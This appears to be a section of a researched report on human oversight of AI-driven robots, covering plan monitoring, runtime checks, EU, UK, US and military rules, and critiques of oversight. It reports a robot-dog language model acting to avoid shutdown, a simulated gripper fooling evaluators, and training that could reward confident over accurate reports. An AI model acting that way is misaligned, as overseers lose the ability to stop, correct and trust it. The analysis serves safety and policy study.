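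Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The terms in the company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) rule out safety-critical uses, including healthcare and transport. A robot that uses these models near people therefore still needs a separate scanner, or limits on its speed and force.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on household hazards. The best recognised more than 90% of unsafe actions, but producing a long plan that stayed safe throughout was much harder. Part of the gap may arise because risk accumulates with each step. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being safe, 74% of 30-step plans contain no unsafe step, compared with 13% of 200-step plans. Steps can also be dangerous in combination, as when a robot puts a towel on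 a cooker and later turns the cooker on.

One remedy is a planner that recognises when it needs help. Google's newest test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts that a task is impossible and asks a person when it is uncertain. Waymo's cars rely on a similar ability, which failed at closed freeway lanes.

### Reading the plan before the robot moves

When a planner writes in plain words, a human monitor has an explanation of the robot's next move before it happens, which the operator in Tempe did not have. With a human in the loop, there is also time to read the plan and object to it.

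A sensible plan can still go wrong when the robot carries it out. In one Butter-Bench incident, the model tried to warn people about a staircase by moving closer to photograph it, but controlled the robot so imprecisely that it drove over the edge. A monitor who read the plan would probably have approved it. Similarly, a plan to fly through a doorway is reasonable unless the model has mistaken a wall for the doorway. Monitors therefore need their own view of the scene and a way to stop the robot once it is moving.

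Human monitors need time to read what they approve. In the second Project Fetch experiment, a researcher approved Opus 4.7's commands, but the model wrote about 1,000 lines of code in 12 minutes. To check all of it as it was written, the researcher would have had to read more than 80 lines a minute. Approval at that speed could easily become the "veneer" of oversight that Manheim and Homewood describe.

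Anthropic expects this problem to grow. Programmers using AI approved nearly every action at first, but within months they were letting models work with little intervention. Once robots become similarly reliable, companies will be tempted to treat human oversight as a cost. It would be better to require approval only for the few actions that could hurt someone, so that the monitor has time to consider them properly.

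### Automatic checks

A runtime check is a separate program that can block or interrupt an action without waiting for a person. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) placed one between a planner and a simulated robot. Before each action, the program checked whether the robot had permission and whether the action broke any rules for that environment. During the action, it compared the robot's measurements with set limits. If something went wrong, it could stop the robot, try to return it to a safe state or hand control to a person.

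Across 1,000 simulated trials, the system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Simpler systems that checked actions only in advance blocked about as many. Continued checking helped when conditions changed after an action had started. In those cases, the robot carried on unsafely 22.2% of the time with continued checking and every time without it. The system detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action, while the systems that checked only in advance detected none.

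These are useful improvements, but nearly 4% of unauthorised actions still got through, and more than 20% of unsafe actions continued. Results on a physical robot could be worse, because its sensors are less reliable than simulated ones.

The check also needs information that does not come from the planner. A rule against driving down stairs fails if the planner has labelled the stairs as a ramp and the check relies on that label. DART's collision avoidance system failed for the same reason. A sensor that points at the floor and stops the wheels at an edge works however the planner has labelled the stairs.

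The stop button should also work independently of the language model. In 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reported a demonstration in which a language model running a robot dog sometimes acted to avoid being switched off. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less common in simulated trials but did not end it. The cause is disputed. According to BlueDot, Google DeepMind researchers had attributed similar behaviour in Palisade's earlier software tests to ambiguous instructions, not self-preservation. Either way, the button should act directly on the motors.

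## Rules that require human oversight

A stop button that acts directly on a robot's motors is useful only if someone is responsible for pressing it. Several laws now require someone to have that responsibility, but few require the person to watch all the time. Of the rules in the table, only California's rule for test cars with a driver on board clearly requires continuous monitoring.

| Rule | Who oversees | Continuously? | What they must be able to do | Who answers for failure |
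|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People chosen by the organisation using the system | Only if the risk calls for it | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | The provider for its design, the user organisation for its use |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A remote supervisor | No | Receive information and alerts; stop the machine, restart it or move it to safety | The manufacturer for its design, the employer for its use |
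| California, testing with a driver | A trained test driver | Yes | Take over immediately | The company holding the permit, and possibly the driver |
| California, no driver | Remote staff | They monitor the car's status, not its driving | Talk to passengers and emergency crews | The company holding the permit |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, no driver | A licensed operator | No | Deal with problems during the journey | The company behind the driving system, and the operator for its own duties |
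| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and weapon operators | Not specified | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 describes the overseer's needs in more detail than the other rules. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider must enable them to:

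- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

The last requirement could be hard to meet for a humanoid, which may fall on somebody when its power goes off.

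Article 14 requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so one system might need constant watching and another only occasional checks. It sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from their face or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Robots have no equivalent rule, although a second person in the car might have prevented the Tempe crash.

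The duty concerning automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can use the manual to warn about complacency, but cannot stop a customer from making one person work a ten-hour shift alone. The duty will probably also be difficult to enforce, according to the paper.

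The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards that would turn Article 14 into specific design requirements are also late. The one covering human oversight was still a working draft in April, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026).

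Even after 2028, Article 14 will not apply directly to most of the robots in the cases described so far. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars to vehicle law, and the Omnibus removed machinery from the Act's direct scope.

### The Machinery Regulation

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that lawmakers wanted to spare manufacturers two overlapping assessments of the same machine. The European Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* objects that workers can die when an AI safety component fails. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but concedes that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

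The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. For about a year and a half after that, a new factory robot may have to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements but no binding version of Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers human oversight.

The Regulation has its own oversight rule for autonomous mobile machinery, called the supervisory function. According to HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, a supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely. Computer&Automation's *Forced to act* adds that the supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position. The Regulation does not require this remote supervision to be continuous, so the machine must alert the supervisor when it needs attention. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

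According to the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, a machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor has ordered the movement. The supervisor is therefore not the main protection against a collision.

### A supervisor for a warehouse robot

In a hypothetical example of the supervisory function, one supervisor in an office oversees 40 warehouse robots. Each robot carries shelves at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared.

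Suppose a worker steps out three metres ahead of the robot. If its scanner takes 0.2 seconds to react, the robot travels 0.4 metres before braking and 1 metre while braking, so it stops in time. If it had to wait five seconds for the supervisor to read an alert, look at the picture and press a button, it would need 11 metres to stop. The requirement for independent safety functions is therefore essential, however attentive the supervisor is.

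The supervisor becomes useful once the robot has stopped. Suppose it stops because something is touching its side, and sends an alert. The cause might be loose plastic film, or it might be a worker who has fallen. The Regulation allows a remote restart only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are functioning. To decide properly, this supervisor would need to see:

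- the robot's position and the route it will take if it restarts;
- live pictures of the floor on every side of the robot, including close to its wheels;
- which sensor stopped it, and whether that sensor still detects something;
- whether its scanner and brakes are working.

The warehouse would need ceiling cameras or a colleague who could walk over and look. An "obstacle cleared" message would not be enough, because it comes from the same software that may have misjudged the obstacle, and the robot's front camera would not show a worker lying behind the robot.

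The supervisor must then choose whether to keep the robot still, restart it or send it somewhere safe. Moving it matters if it has stopped in front of a fire exit. None of these commands should switch off the scanner, so that if the supervisor restarts the robot by mistake, it still stops before hitting anyone the scanner can detect. The Regulation does not cover road vehicles, but the Cruise car in San Francisco needed a similar rule.

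This rule does not limit how many robots one person may supervise. If each robot sends an alert every two hours and each alert takes 90 seconds to handle, 40 robots produce 20 alerts an hour, which occupy the supervisor for 30 minutes. If a network fault stops all 40 at once, however, the last robot waits an hour. The robots are safe while they wait, but a manager who wants the shelves moving may press the supervisor to approve restarts without looking carefully.

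### Driverless vehicles in California and Britain

California's oversight rules depend on whether the car has a driver. During testing with a driver, the driver must either control the car or actively monitor it, ready to take over immediately. Uber gave its operator in Arizona the same job. Without a driver, the company must monitor the car's status and maintain a communication link, but nobody has to watch the road through the car's cameras. Status monitoring can detect a lost connection or a failed sensor, but it would not detect a car with no faults entering a closed lane, which is the behaviour that led the state to bar Waymo from its freeways.

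The state has strengthened its rules for what happens after something goes wrong. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars away from an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. Remote staff are much better suited to meeting these limits than to preventing a collision, because they have enough time to understand the situation. At the federal level, Senator Markey has pressed for rules on remote staff.

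Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle". If a car needs a person to watch the road and correct its mistakes, that person is still the driver. A manufacturer cannot call such a car self-driving and rely on the driver's attention to make it safe.

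The Act makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the car drives. Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who could drive but does not have to watch. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car gives adequate warning. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with breakdowns and other problems. Companies that hide safety information from the authorities can face criminal charges.

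This arrangement avoids asking people to supervise a reliable machine for hours, which they do badly. It also makes safety depend heavily on the test a vehicle must pass before authorisation, because no attentive person will be there to compensate for a mistake in that test. The government intends to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Autonomous weapons

US military policy on autonomous weapons is looser about the human role. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. A commander who authorises a battery in advance to fire automatically at missiles has exercised judgement, but whether the level was appropriate depends on what the commander knew about nearby aircraft.

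The directive is more specific about preparation. Weapons must undergo rigorous hardware and software checks and realistic tests, and the military must establish training and procedures for each system. The Patriot crews of 2003 had lacked training on their system's known errors. The Department of Defense also requires people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive does not cover unarmed robots or mines.

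Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, cites reports that a presidential memorandum ordered a revision by about 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update and points out that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons". The definition matters because it determines which weapons need the strictest review.

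Congress may put part of the policy into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep lethal force under human authority. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but does not explain what that judgement would involve. The bill would also make some of the directive's testing procedures compulsory. The testing requirement may prove more useful, because an inspector can check whether a test took place, whereas almost any arrangement could be described as including human judgement.

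Since 2023, a group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible international agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. The draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In a UN General Assembly committee in November 2025, 156 states voted for further work and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The experts' mandate ran until the Convention's review conference in November 2026. The talks have not produced a binding treaty, and because the Convention's members decide by consensus, a single military power can block one.

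### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, doubts that such rules protect people. (He is not the Marc Green who analysed the Tempe crash.) He made his argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies.

Oversight rules assume that a person can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people often follow its bad advice and override its good advice. If so, the presence of an overseer is no reason to allow a system that would be too unreliable by itself. Yet governments often use oversight rules to justify such systems, so an ineffective safeguard makes them look acceptable. When a system then causes harm, the overseer takes the blame, although the people who built, bought and approved the system had more power to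 prevent the harm.

Green's evidence comes mostly from software that advises officials, such as scores predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, so it does not apply perfectly to robots. A judge may never learn that a score was wrong, whereas a monitor can usually see that a robot has hit something. But monitors have much less time to respond than judges do. His point about blame applies well to robots. After the Tempe crash, for example, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber.

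The flight simulator experiments showed that human oversight can work for a short time, when people have one task, a clear signal and enough failures to keep them alert. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is therefore too strong in claiming that no evidence shows oversight works. Managers can test whether their workplace provides these conditions.

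Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight, and then to submit the plan to public review. Supporters of well-designed oversight want much the same evidence, but differ from Green mainly over what should happen while it is missing. Green would keep the system out of use, whereas Article 14 requires providers to enable people to intervene but does not itself require anyone to measure how often those interventions succeed.

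### Keeping people in the loop

Evidence from a single test may also go out of date as the overseer's skills and habits change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on computers, but build on Bainbridge's point that supervisors lose practice at the task they oversee. People who supervise agents also get so many permission requests that they start approving them without reading, which researchers call approval fatigue.

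A feedback loop could make this worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour confident summaries over accurate ones. The simulated gripper misled human evaluators in the same way, by only appearing to hold its object.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The researchers agree that better tools are necessary, but note that an explanation can be wrong and a tired person may not read it. Their strongest evidence comes from decades of research into automation. Some of the newer evidence, such as users' own accounts and early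 measurements of brain activity, is much weaker.

Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the machine, and keeping the overseer's pay independent of output. They also suggest planting known errors to find out whether the overseer catches them. The warehouse could do this by occasionally placing a dummy beside a stopped robot whose motors it has secretly disabled. If supervisors refuse to restart the robot in all of *n* tests, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of mistakes is below:

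*3 / n*

With 60 tests and no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is 5%. That may be too high when a wrong decision could lead to someone being crushed, which is a reason to keep the scanner active during every restart. Planted errors are also a form of workplace surveillance, and supervisors who learn to recognise the dummy may look for dummies instead of people.

### Matching oversight to risk and reversibility

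Asking for approval less often would reduce fatigue, provided the remaining requests are the important ones. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out this approach. Its companion report on AI agents recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A person might approve an action beforehand, watch it happen or review a batch of finished work, sometimes with help from another AI system.

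The same report recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls the agent cannot tamper with. Reversal is where robots differ most from software. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can undo a kick. Time also matters more, since a program can wait at a checkpoint while a moving robot may not be able to. For the warehouse robot, the grading might look like this:

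| Action | Can somebody undo it? | Is there time to ask? | Suitable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two empty aisles | Yes | Yes | A weekly review of routes |
| Braking for a worker | Not if it fails | No | An automatic scanner and a speed limit, tested beforehand |
| Restarting after contact | Not if someone is underneath | Yes | Approval by a supervisor who can see the area |
| Lifting a shelf over a walkway | Not if it falls | Yes | Approval, after staff close the walkway |

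Asking for approval makes sense only in the last two rows. A rule based on risk alone would also require approval for braking, and the wait would cause the accident the rule was meant to prevent.

For long tasks, designers must also decide how far apart to place the checks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, offer a simple calculation. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were correct, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep this above a target τ, the checks can be at most this many steps apart, rounded down:

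*L = ln τ / ln p*

To have a 90% chance of no errors between checks, a robot that gets 99% of steps right needs a check every 10 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right needs a check every 105. An irreversible action needs a check beforehand, however recent the last check was. The checker also needs information from outside the system's own records. If a correct run and a faulty one leave identical records, nobody can tell them apart from those records alone, just as the Patriot crew could not identify the Tornado from its symbol.

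Bengio and colleagues would let agents earn more autonomy by performing reliably. This is reasonable, but proving reliability takes a long time when failures are rare. By the same rule as for the dummy tests, a company needs about 30,000 restarts without a dangerous error to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 is dangerous. Those restarts are good evidence only about the same software in similar conditions. Waymo's school bus error came with a new software release, so a robot with more autonomy should lose at least some of it after a major update, until new tests show that the robot is still reliable.
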